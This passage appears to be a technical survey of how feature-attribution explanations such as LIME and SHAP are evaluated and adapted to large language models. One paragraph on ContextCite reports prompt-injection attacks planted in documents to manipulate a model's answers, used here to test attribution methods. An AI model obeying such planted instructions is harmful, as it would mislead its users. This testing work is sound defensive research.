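I is a random change to the input, and φᵀI is the change in output that the scores φ predict. When the change switches units off, φᵀI is the sum of those units' scores. A low value shows only that the scores predict the effects of the tested changes.

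A *deletion curve* tests only the order of the scores. The tester removes the unit with the highest score, then the next, and records the output after each step. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the resulting falls:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top k units)]

The sum runs from k = 0 to L, the number of units removed. An *insertion curve* starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the units in the same order. A steep fall in the first test, or a steep rise in the second, shows that the ranking puts influential units first. In the loan example, the scores explain a low output, so removing the units should raise it. Removing debt, then income, then the job raises the output from 44 to 70, then 76, then 80, an average rise of 23.5 points. Removing them in the reverse order gives an average rise of 15.5. Doubling debt's score would change neither average,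 because the ranking would stay the same.

Two further measures suit explanations that select a few units, R, such as the important words in a review. DeYoung and colleagues (2020) introduced both in *ERASER*:

- *Sufficiency*: f(x) − f(only R)
- *Comprehensiveness*: f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because a low score means the selected units can support the prediction by themselves. Comprehensiveness should be high, which means the prediction depends on those units.

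All of these tests run the model on inputs with missing parts, which may be unlike anything in its training data. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids this problem. The tester removes the features an explainer ranks highest, trains a new model without them and measures how much accuracy falls. A large fall shows that the removed features carried information the remaining ones could not replace. But the test examines the new model, not the one the explanation describes. If two columns are identical and the original model used only one, removing that column would barely lower accuracy, even though the explainer was right to rank it first.

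### Tests that resemble the explainer

A removal test can give a better score to an explainer that removes features in the same way. The simpler method in the loan example, called *feature ablation*, switches off each unit alone and uses the effects as its scores, which are −18, −26 and −4. If an infidelity test also removes one unit at a time, ablation gets a perfect 0 for any model, while SHAP's scores of −12, −20 and −4 get 24. If all seven possible removals are equally likely instead, SHAP does better, with 20.6 against ablation's 41.1.

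SHAP has a similar advantage on other tests. KernelSHAP's regression minimises this kind of squared error, weighted by the Shapley kernel. If a test used those weights to sample which features to remove, it would therefore rank exact SHAP values above any other scores with the same total. A test that replaces removed features with their averages also favours an explainer that does the same.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, found this effect in a benchmark of 32 datasets and three types of model. One of their metrics, the faithfulness estimate, measures how well an explanation's scores match the changes in output when features are perturbed, on a scale from −1 to 1. They grouped the results by the models' accuracy and by whether all the models had classified a case correctly. The group averages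 ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 for feature ablation, 0.21 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. They suggest that ablation did so well because it and the metric use similar perturbations.

They also removed features cumulatively in order of their scores, as in a deletion curve. On this test, the three methods' averages were within about 0.04 of each other in every group. Ablation's large lead on the first measure is therefore weak evidence that it explains models better. LIME and KernelSHAP each had only 200 samples per explanation, although the tables averaged 93 features, so the comparison is little guide to how well either method would do with more samples.

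A removal test sometimes cannot distinguish a good feature ranking from a bad one. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a fidelity of about 0.62 for both SHAP and LIME on a gradient-boosting model, whether the test removed the top 3 features or 82. On a neural network, removing the top 3 gave 0.98 for LIME and 0.84 for SHAP, so a tie on one model does not mean the methods are equally good on another.

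### Models with known contributions

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that classified book and DVD reviews (2,000 of each), using at most ten words for any one review. With 15,000 samples and at most ten words per explanation, LIME found on average more than 90% of the words the classifier had used. A rival method that removed words one by one did much worse on the trees, where deleting a single word often doesn't change the prediction. The test measured only how many of the right words LIME found, not the signs or sizes of their scores, and it did not penalise LIME for including irrelevant words.

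Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, also checked the sizes of the scores. They used models that add up separate parts, each depending on one or more features, so the contribution of every part is known. LIME and SHAP score each feature separately, so when a part combined two features, they added the two scores before comparing them with the part's true contribution. Their error measure, cosine distance, is 0 when the explanation has the same proportions as the true contributions and 1 when the two are unrelated.

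| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO (credit) | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO (credit) | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

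SHAP matched the GAMs almost exactly, as Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem on additive models predicts, after Carmichael and Scheirer restored the missing constants by adding each part's true average to SHAP's scores for that part. This adjustment made the definitions match but also supplied some of the correct answer, which may have lowered SHAP's error. On 2,000 artificial models, every explainer's error grew with the number of features and with the number and size of the interactions.

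They also checked whether explainers that predicted the model's output more accurately had more faithful scores. The rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, depending on the data and model. Each correlation is based on only four or five explainers, but the low values fit the point that a surrogate can match the model's output for the wrong reasons.

In *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang obtained much worse results for SHAP. On GAMs trained on nine datasets, the weighted rank correlation with the exact ranking ranged from −0.01 to 0.77 for SHAP and from −0.04 to 0.58 for LIME. Given Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem, SHAP's low correlations probably come from sampling error or from a mismatch between SHAP's scores and the "exact" ones. Sun and colleagues compared the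 rankings without the kind of adjustment Carmichael and Scheirer made.

Sun and colleagues also studied small neural networks made of many linear pieces, using a software tool that extracts the exact formula for each piece. They trained networks of increasing complexity on German credit data and explained 50 cases for each network. When the network had 634 pieces, LIME put an average of 13% of its top five features in the correct position, and SHAP 19%. The most complex networks were badly overfitted, however, and a bank would be unlikely to choose one. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the formula for one piece describes the model only around the case, whereas SHAP compares the case with the whole background.

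In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built neural networks by hand, each with one known behaviour. In the "conflicting" network, some features cancel the effects of others. In the "interacting" network, the weight of one feature depends on another. The table shows the mean squared error of the scores, averaged over five trials. Shapley value sampling estimates the same values as KernelSHAP by a different method.

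| Network's behaviour | LIME | KernelSHAP | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Conflicting features | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| Interacting features | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| All conditions must hold (AND) | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the errors of LIME and KernelSHAP to their linear surrogates. This can't be the full explanation for KernelSHAP, because its regression returns exact Shapley values for any model if it includes every coalition. The gap between the last two columns is more likely sampling error, which more model queries would reduce. The "true" scores also depend on the baseline, usually zero, that Lee and colleagues used to replace inputs. An explainer with a different baseline could be correct by its own definition and still have a large error.

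### Testing ordinary models

For most models, the features' true contributions are unknown, so explanations can't be checked against them. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) adapt *metamorphic testing*, a software engineering technique for testing programs whose correct output is unknown. The technique checks whether a program's outputs for different inputs are related as they should be. For example, if an explanation ranks one feature above another, shifting the first should change the prediction more than shifting the second by the same amount.

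Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for California house prices and 27 for wine quality. They explained each model with SHAP and LIME, then shifted the features one at a time.

| Test result | SHAP, housing | LIME, housing | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between scores and effects | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
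| Top feature had no more effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Low-scoring features that still had an effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Ratio of the top two scores did not match their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random scores would have a rank correlation of about zero, so both methods found real information about the models. The dataset mattered much more than the choice between SHAP and LIME. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the wine models were harder to explain because their eleven chemical features are correlated. The last row suggests that a score of 20 may not mean twice the effect of a score of 10, even when the ranking is right.

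SHAP can fail this test even when its scores are computed correctly. In a linear model, for example, it gives a score of zero to a feature with a steep slope but an average value, although shifting that feature would change the prediction considerably. The failure still matters to a user who wants to know how the model responds to small changes.

Some benchmarks combine different properties into one result. *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a rival method, ranks explainers on measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. KernelSHAP's overall rank was 3.74 and LIME's was 5.51, where lower is better. These ranks do not show which method is more faithful, because a method can also rank better by being simpler or more robust.

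### Stability between runs, inputs and methods

LIME and KernelSHAP sample at random, so their scores can vary between runs, as experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Patel showed. Users can take more samples to reduce this variation, or repeat the explanation and report how much the scores vary. Kim and colleagues similarly refit the surrogate for their dataset summaries on resampled data. They report its stability separately from R² because a stable surrogate can still fit badly.

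A second kind of stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *Average sensitivity* is the mean change in the explanation across such alterations, and *maximum sensitivity* is the largest. Pereira and colleagues made 20 small alterations to each case. In one typical group, the average sensitivity was 0.18 for LIME and 1.36 for KernelSHAP. LIME was generally the most stable of their three methods, but it also had the lowest faithfulness estimates in most groups. Part of KernelSHAP's variation may have been sampling noise, because it used only 200 samples per explanation.

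Different methods can also disagree about the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues (2024) call this the "disagreement problem" and measure it by comparing the k features with the largest scores in each explanation:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- *Rank agreement* also requires the same position.
- *Sign agreement* requires the same sign, but not the same position.
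- *Signed rank agreement* requires both.

Suppose one method ranks debt first, income second and job third, all with negative scores. Another ranks income first, debt second and job third, with only job's score positive. Their feature agreement is 1, their sign agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3. Their signed rank agreement is 0, because job is the only feature in the same position and its signs differ. A single agreement score can therefore make the same two explanations look identical or completely different, depending on the measure.

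Sun and colleagues applied these measures to the top five features of their credit models. The signed rank agreement between LIME and SHAP was 0.82 for a network with 11 linear pieces and 0.24 for one with 634. The methods disagreed most on the complex models, where users most need an explanation. But agreement would not have proved them right, since both methods could misrank a feature in the same way.

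### Why a stable explanation can be wrong

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the one produced after a small change, such as adding noise to the input or retraining the model. An explanation that never changes has an ERI of 1.

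An explainer that gives every input the same scores is perfectly stable, even though it never queries the model. When Sengupta and colleagues tested such an explainer for stability over time, it had a perfect ERI of 1, but a linear model trained on its top features had an R² of about zero. A method based on the model's slopes had an ERI of only 0.21, but a linear model trained on its top features had an R² of 0.87. They conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient.

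Their main comparison includes a version of SHAP for neural networks, but not LIME. It is also hard to use as a ranking because one of the distances reported for SHAP is negative, which the definition does not allow.

Even the claim that reliability is necessary needs a qualification, because instability is a fault only when the explanation changes more than the model's behaviour does. If a lending model takes off 20 points when debt passes £10,000, two otherwise identical applicants who owe £9,990 and £10,010 receive scores 20 points apart. A faithful explanation should differ between them too.

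Spieker and colleagues found that LIME's explanations may sometimes be too stable. On the wine data, LIME named the same top feature for all 27 models on almost every input, while SHAP named different top features in 12% of the model pairs. LIME may have found a feature that dominates every model, or it may have hidden differences between them. The differences SHAP found were not clearly better evidence, since 66% of them failed a test requiring each model to be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is.

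### When two measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show how two measures can reverse a ranking. Their model has four on/off features and an output of 20 when all are on. With two features on, the relevant outputs are:

| Features on | Output |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |

Explanation A selects features 2 and 3, and explanation B selects 3 and 4. Keeping only the selected features lowers the output by 13 for A and 14 for B, so A is better on sufficiency. Removing the selected features lowers it by 15 for A and 19 for B, so B is better on comprehensiveness.

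Explanation C selects features 1 and 2 and does worse than both other explanations, with 19 on sufficiency and 14 on comprehensiveness. But its infidelity is zero when the test removes one feature at a time, because its scores equal the effects of removing each of the four features alone. All three measures give exact results here, so their disagreement cannot be due to noise.

Shanklin and colleagues locate such disagreements by dividing each measure into three parts: the inputs compared, the method for evaluating each comparison, and the method for combining the results. The table shows these parts for five of their eight measures.

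| Measure | Inputs compared with the original | Judgement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly altered inputs | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs without random sets of features | Fall in output, paired with the sum of the removed scores | Correlation |
| AOPC | Inputs without the top 1, 2, 3... features | Fall in output | Average |
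| Comprehensiveness | Input without the selected features | Fall in output | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Selected features only | How little the output falls | Single comparison |

In the loan example, changing only the first part reversed the order of SHAP and feature ablation. ROAR does not fit this scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement arises because the shared idea of faithfulness is incomplete, not because researchers have rival ideas of it or measure the same quantity imperfectly. All the measures check whether an explanation's claim about the model is correct, but a list of scores can be read as several different claims. A high score for a word could mean that the prediction depends on the word, that the word is enough to produce the prediction, or that deleting it would lower the output by a certain amount.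 Researchers have to choose which claim to test based on how the explanation will be used.

This argument does not justify every disagreement. The gap between KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling in *XAI-Units* looks like an error in estimating a single quantity, which no choice of purpose would make acceptable. Developers might also choose a purpose, and with it a measure, after seeing which measure favours their method. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to publish their choices and the reasons for them, which would at least make this easier to notice.

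They try out their approach on a method from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which uses Shapley values to choose the main reasons to give a refused credit applicant. The purpose of the explanation helps determine the off values. Applicants want to know where they fell short of approval, so they should be compared with someone who only just qualified, not with an ideal customer.

An explanation's purpose does not determine how it should treat interactions between factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley's formula gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice to the applicant with room for two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either unlisted factor would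 lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt them to check it.

Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one does not remove the penalty, so neither would appear among the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases. They leave users of the Shapley ranking to justify why shares of a joint effect should decide which reasons an applicant sees.

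## Do the methods carry over to large language models?

LIME and SHAP explain a single number, such as a credit score or the probability of a class. A large language model produces text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its input can be thousands of tokens long, each query takes a lot of computation, and removing a word can change what the other words mean. Researchers have adapted both methods, mainly by using larger units of text and fewer queries. A few dozen queries are often enough to find the sentences an answer depended on, but explaining it in terms of individual words usually takes many more.

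### Turning an answer into a number

The most common approach keeps the original answer fixed and measures how probable it remains when part of the input is removed. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the input and the tokens before it. For example, if the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.36. If removing one sentence of the input lowers the second probability to 0.1, the product falls to 0.045. Its natural logarithm falls by 2.08, which is the number to explain. Logarithms are convenient because the product is tiny for long answers.

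One pass over the input and the fixed answer gives the probability of every token in the answer, so the model doesn't have to generate new text. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which computes Shapley values for models that read both images and text, uses this to score the input separately for each token of the answer. If the input has L tokens and the answer has T, each query takes about (L + T)/L times as much compute as one for the input alone. For a 1,000-token input and a 50-token answer, that is 5% more compute.

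Some commercial services return only text, without probabilities, so the explainer has to request a new answer for each altered input and measure how similar it is to the original answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared several such measures with log-probability. Log-probability ranked the input's parts clearly differently from the other measures, but it performed well whichever measure they used for testing, so they recommend it when it is available. Of the text-only measures, BERTScore, which uses a separate language model to compare two texts, approximated log-probability best.

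The log-probability of the original wording can fall even if the model would have given the same answer in other words. A similarity score can allow for paraphrase, but it depends on how a second model measures similarity. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more people thought the BERTScore explanations reflected how the model wrote its summary. The automated tests had not shown this advantage, and the participants could judge only how convincing the explanations looked.

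### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted LIME to a model that answers a question using supplied documents. Each sentence of the documents has a switch, and switching it off deletes the sentence. The method has four steps:

1. Draw random settings of the switches, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each setting v, compute the probability p(v) of the original answer.
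3. Convert p(v) to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a weighted sum can take any value but a probability cannot.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the switches to the log-odds, using the lasso to set most weights to zero.

The surrogate's weights are the attribution scores. A score of 2 means the surrogate estimates that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the answer by e², or about 7.4. To explain one statement within a longer answer, the method uses the probability of that statement given the answer up to that point. It reuses the same altered documents for every statement.

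In one example, 32 settings were enough for a text of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression could not estimate 98 weights from 32 results, but the lasso can if only a few sentences matter. The number of settings it needs grows roughly as k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that affect the answer. Doubling the length of a document therefore requires few extra settings if the answer still depends on the same few sentences.

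To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. They also drew new random settings and calculated the rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the actual probabilities. They ran both tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on three datasets, whose average text length ranged from 32 to 166 sentences. With 32 settings, ContextCite matched or outperformed attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. Using 64, 128 or 256 settings could improve the results further.

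The second test checks predictions on inputs with about half their sentences removed, like those used to fit the surrogate. ContextCite has no kernel that gives more weight to settings close to the original, so it is less local than LIME is meant to be. The deletion test stays closer to the full text, but ContextCite's scores still identified more influential sentences than KernelSHAP's did, especially when both methods used few settings.

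Another experiment tested ContextCite on answers whose cause was known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into documents to manipulate the model's answer, and ContextCite gave the inserted text the highest score in more than 95% of the successful attacks. Some of the test sets were small, with 20 handwritten attacks and 22 computer-optimised ones for Phi-3-mini. Results were weaker for individual words than for sentences. An answer may depend on many words at once, and words affect one another's meaning more than sentences do.

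### When deleting a sentence misleads

Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds of the answer are 4 if at least one is present and 0 if both are missing. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so a *leave-one-out* test (another name for feature ablation) gives both a score of zero. A regression on all four combinations of present and missing sentences gives each a score of 2. This correctly shows that both are relevant but wrongly predicts that deleting one would lower the log-odds by 2.

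*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests this problem by repeating instructions in a prompt and measuring how attribution methods divide credit between the copies. Prompts that combine templates with retrieved documents can easily contain such repetition. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few altered inputs to check the surrogate's predictions before trusting its scores.

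Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. In one of their examples, the input says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John, so the input now falsely says that John visits San Francisco. The change in the answer then reflects this false statement as well as the missing information.

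A third difficulty is that later statements in an answer can depend on earlier ones. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, deleting the source of the birth year may barely affect the probability of "34", because the model can still use the "1990" in its own answer. The source would get a low score even though the stated age indirectly depends on it.

### Cheaper explanations since ContextCite

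With 32 settings, ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the original answer, although the queries can run in parallel. *TracLLM* (2025) finds that ContextCite is worse than the best available methods at tracing answers back through long inputs. Later methods have reduced the computation, often by using information from inside the model.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) proposed AT2, which uses the model's attention weights to predict the effect of deletions. These weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it generates the next one. The model computes them separately in many *attention heads*, some of which are much more informative than others. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head from 2,000 examples, with 32 random deletions each.

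This training takes about 64,000 passes through the model, as many as ContextCite would need to explain 2,000 answers at 32 settings each. Explaining a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single pass. In tests on models including Llama-3.1-8B, AT2's scores were about as good as those from surrogates fitted separately to each answer with many deletions. But AT2 needs access to the model's attention heads, so unlike LIME, it can't treat the model as a black box.

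*AttriBoT* (2024) makes leave-one-out tests cheaper by running them on a smaller model or by first testing groups of sentences. Both shortcuts trade accuracy for speed. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, instead give a mathematical guarantee. For a maximum error proportional to ε, the number of model evaluations grows as

√log(1/ε) / ε

This formula does not include the number of tokens, whereas ordinary leave-one-out needs one evaluation per token. The algorithm gradually reduces each token's influence instead of deleting the token, and uses derivatives to predict the effect of removing it completely. The guarantee requires *stability*, meaning that higher-order effects shrink quickly enough. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary query.

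Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and found behaviour consistent with stability. But even a perfect estimate would have the same weakness as leave-one-out tests, in that two sentences stating the same fact would both score zero.

### From sentences to words

To estimate which words in a sentence mattered to a model's answer, *TokenSHAP* (2024) uses random sampling to approximate Shapley values for individual tokens. It reports better agreement with human judgements than earlier methods. As with hand-marked image patches, such agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model.

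Estimating Shapley values in large experiments can take a very large number of model queries. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affected five language models. The main experiment tested 200 coalitions for each of 285 questions, which took 285,000 queries across the five models. Follow-up tests brought the total to about 1.4 million. With the SHAP package's default of 2,248 coalitions for 100 units, the main experiment alone would have taken 3.2 million queries. The paper argues that 200 coalitions were enough to detect the adjectives with large effects.

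The MExGen framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues saves queries by scoring sentences first, then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. Suppose a text has 50 sentences of 20 words each, and the explainer uses ten queries per unit. Scoring all 1,000 words would take 10,000 queries. Scoring the sentences takes 500, and splitting the top two into words leaves 48 sentences and 40 words to score, which takes another 880. However, a decisive word may never get its own score if its sentence scores low.

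MExGen can use different explainers. C-LIME is a version of LIME that alters only a few units at a time, so its samples stay close to the original text. L-SHAP computes Shapley-style scores using only combinations of neighbouring units, which requires fewer queries but ignores interactions between distant parts of a document. The table compares them with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP package's default method for text. The test removes up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring. A higher number means a larger change in the output.

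| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

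C-LIME and L-SHAP did better than PartitionSHAP in every row, but some gaps are small. The models tested are also much smaller and older than today's leading ones. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has since applied MExGen with L-SHAP to newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scoring sentences first and then the words of the highest-scoring sentence.

### Interactions among hundreds of words

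Scores for single words can miss the meaning of a phrase. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although masking "never" alone makes the sentence negative. Earlier interaction indices could score the pair, but they test every possible group up to a chosen size, which limits them to about 20 units.

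SPEX represents the model's output as a sum of coefficients, one for each group of units, and assumes that only a few groups matter. A group's coefficient is added when an even number of its units are on and subtracted when an odd number are. In a simplified version of the example, the output is 1 if "never" and "fails" are both present or both missing, and −1 if only one is present. A single coefficient of 1 for the pair reproduces all four outputs, while both words have Shapley values of zero.

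SPEX finds the large coefficients without trying every group, through a technique that communication systems use to recover messages from noisy signals. SPEX reverses a chosen set of switches throughout its tests. A group's contribution changes sign if that set contains an odd number of the group's units. Repeating this with several different sets gives a pattern of sign changes that identifies the group.

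SPEX can handle about 1,000 units. Its R² on 10,000 random maskings was up to 20% higher than that of methods that score units separately. But it needs about 20,000 queries for 100 units, and it can fail if many groups of units matter. On a dataset of questions that require facts from several articles, SPEX found more of the sentences people had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that those labels list the sentences without grouping them, so they cannot confirm that SPEX found the right combinations.

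Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of queries by a factor of about ten with *ProxySPEX*. They observed that when a group of words has a strong joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, then reads the important groups off the trees. Across four datasets, its explanations were 15–25% more faithful, measured by R², than those of a lasso without interactions.

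| Method | Units in the tests | Queries per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Sentences, 32 to 166 on average | 32 to 256 |
| AT2 | Tokens or sentences | Less than one, after about 64,000 for training |
| MExGen with C-LIME | Sentences, then phrases or words | About 10 per unit |
| SPEX | Up to about 1,000 words or sentences | About 20,000 for 100 units |
| ProxySPEX | 60 to 512 words, sentences or image patches | About 2,000 for 100 units |

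Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of their comparison because its R² had been below zero in earlier tests on inputs of this size. Even correct Shapley values can give a negative R². Suppose ten sentences state the same fact, and the output is 4 if any of them is present and 0 otherwise. Each sentence then has a Shapley value of 0.4. With five sentences present, SHAP's sum is 2 but the output is 4, whereas a constant guess of 4 would be right for 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations of present and absent sentences. Random masking tests mostly use inputs with about half their content removed, where SHAP is not designed to match the model.

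The newest of these methods, ProxySHAP, also fits trees but can correct their errors using the model's actual outputs. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested it on 54 datasets, including text, and found lower errors than with ProxySPEX or a version of KernelSHAP for interactions. ProxySHAP works with thousands of units. The correction reliably improves scores for single units, but it can add more noise than it removes when groups are large. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 units, so explanations of long texts must usually rely on the trees alone.

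### Which text mattered, and what the model did with it

All these methods show which parts of the supplied text an answer depended on, which are not necessarily the parts that support it. A sentence can score high because the model misread it and answered incorrectly as a result, while a sentence that proves the answer can score low if the model had already learned the fact in training.

The scores also leave out the computation that turned the text into an answer. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, a moral puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley. In their version, the trolley heads away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. According to SPEX, the two uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards its mistake. This fits the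 idea that the model was repeating its answer to the original puzzle, but the scores cannot show how it got from those words to its answer.

The same limit applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. AT2 can score the sentences of that reasoning to show which ones the final answer depended on, but the scores do not show that the written steps describe the model's internal computation. Butler and colleagues therefore see their method as a step to take before studying that computation. They also applied it inside a model, by switching attention heads on and off, and found combinations of heads that affected the model's answers.

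### Applying SHAP to features inside a model

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that represents a model's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP could identify the features that affect a language model's output.

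They ran film-review sentences through GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, and used an autoencoder to convert its seventh-layer activations at the last token into 32,768 features. They then trained two *probes*, separate classifiers that predict from these features whether a review is positive. One was linear and the other was a small neural network. They applied SHAP to the probes rather than to GPT-2 itself.

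To measure the features' real effects, the researchers increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The main comparison covered 116 features that were active often enough and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe.

| Rank correlation with the measured effect | Linear probe | Neural probe |
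|---|---|---|
| Importance (size of SHAP score and size of effect) | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| Direction (signed SHAP score and signed effect) | −0.054 | −0.157 |

The correlations for importance were weak but statistically significant, while those for direction were not significant. For the neural probe, SHAP agreed much better with two gradient-based methods (0.62 and 0.42) than with the measured effects, so agreement between explainers was poor evidence of what influenced GPT-2. Part of the gap may come from the probes, which can use features that correlate with positive reviews but have little influence on GPT-2's next word.

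The way the study averages SHAP scores may explain much of the failure on direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its average value in the explained sentences and in the background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero, and chance largely determines its sign. The probe's weights alone had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects. The importance ranking uses the sizes of the same averages, so it may also understate what SHAP can do. SHAP rankings more commonly average the absolute scores, which keeps positive and negative scores from canceling out.

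Scores for individual sentences avoid the cancellation. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active features in 100 sentences, the correlations for direction were positive but still low, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one.

They also added or deleted a single emotional word and checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features that had changed. The result was 0.79 for added words and 0.52 for deleted ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, which makes each one hard to detect. Position may also matter, because the added word always came at the end of the sentence, next to the token where they read the features, while a deleted word could come from anywhere in the sentence.

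## How do people and institutions use these explanations?

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the reader. Researchers have tested LIME and SHAP on people to see whether the scores expose a faulty model, match human intuition or lead to better decisions. The explanations have helped people spot bad models, but professionals have generally not made better decisions with them. Lenders are also interested in these explanations because US law requires them to tell applicants why they refused credit.

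### Finding a planted fault

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier to see whether LIME would expose it. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" for any picture with snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, first without explanations and then with LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

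| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. The students also never saw a good classifier, so the test does not show whether LIME lowers trust only when it should. The fault was also one that LIME could display, because snow, unlike a sepia tone, fills particular patches of a picture.

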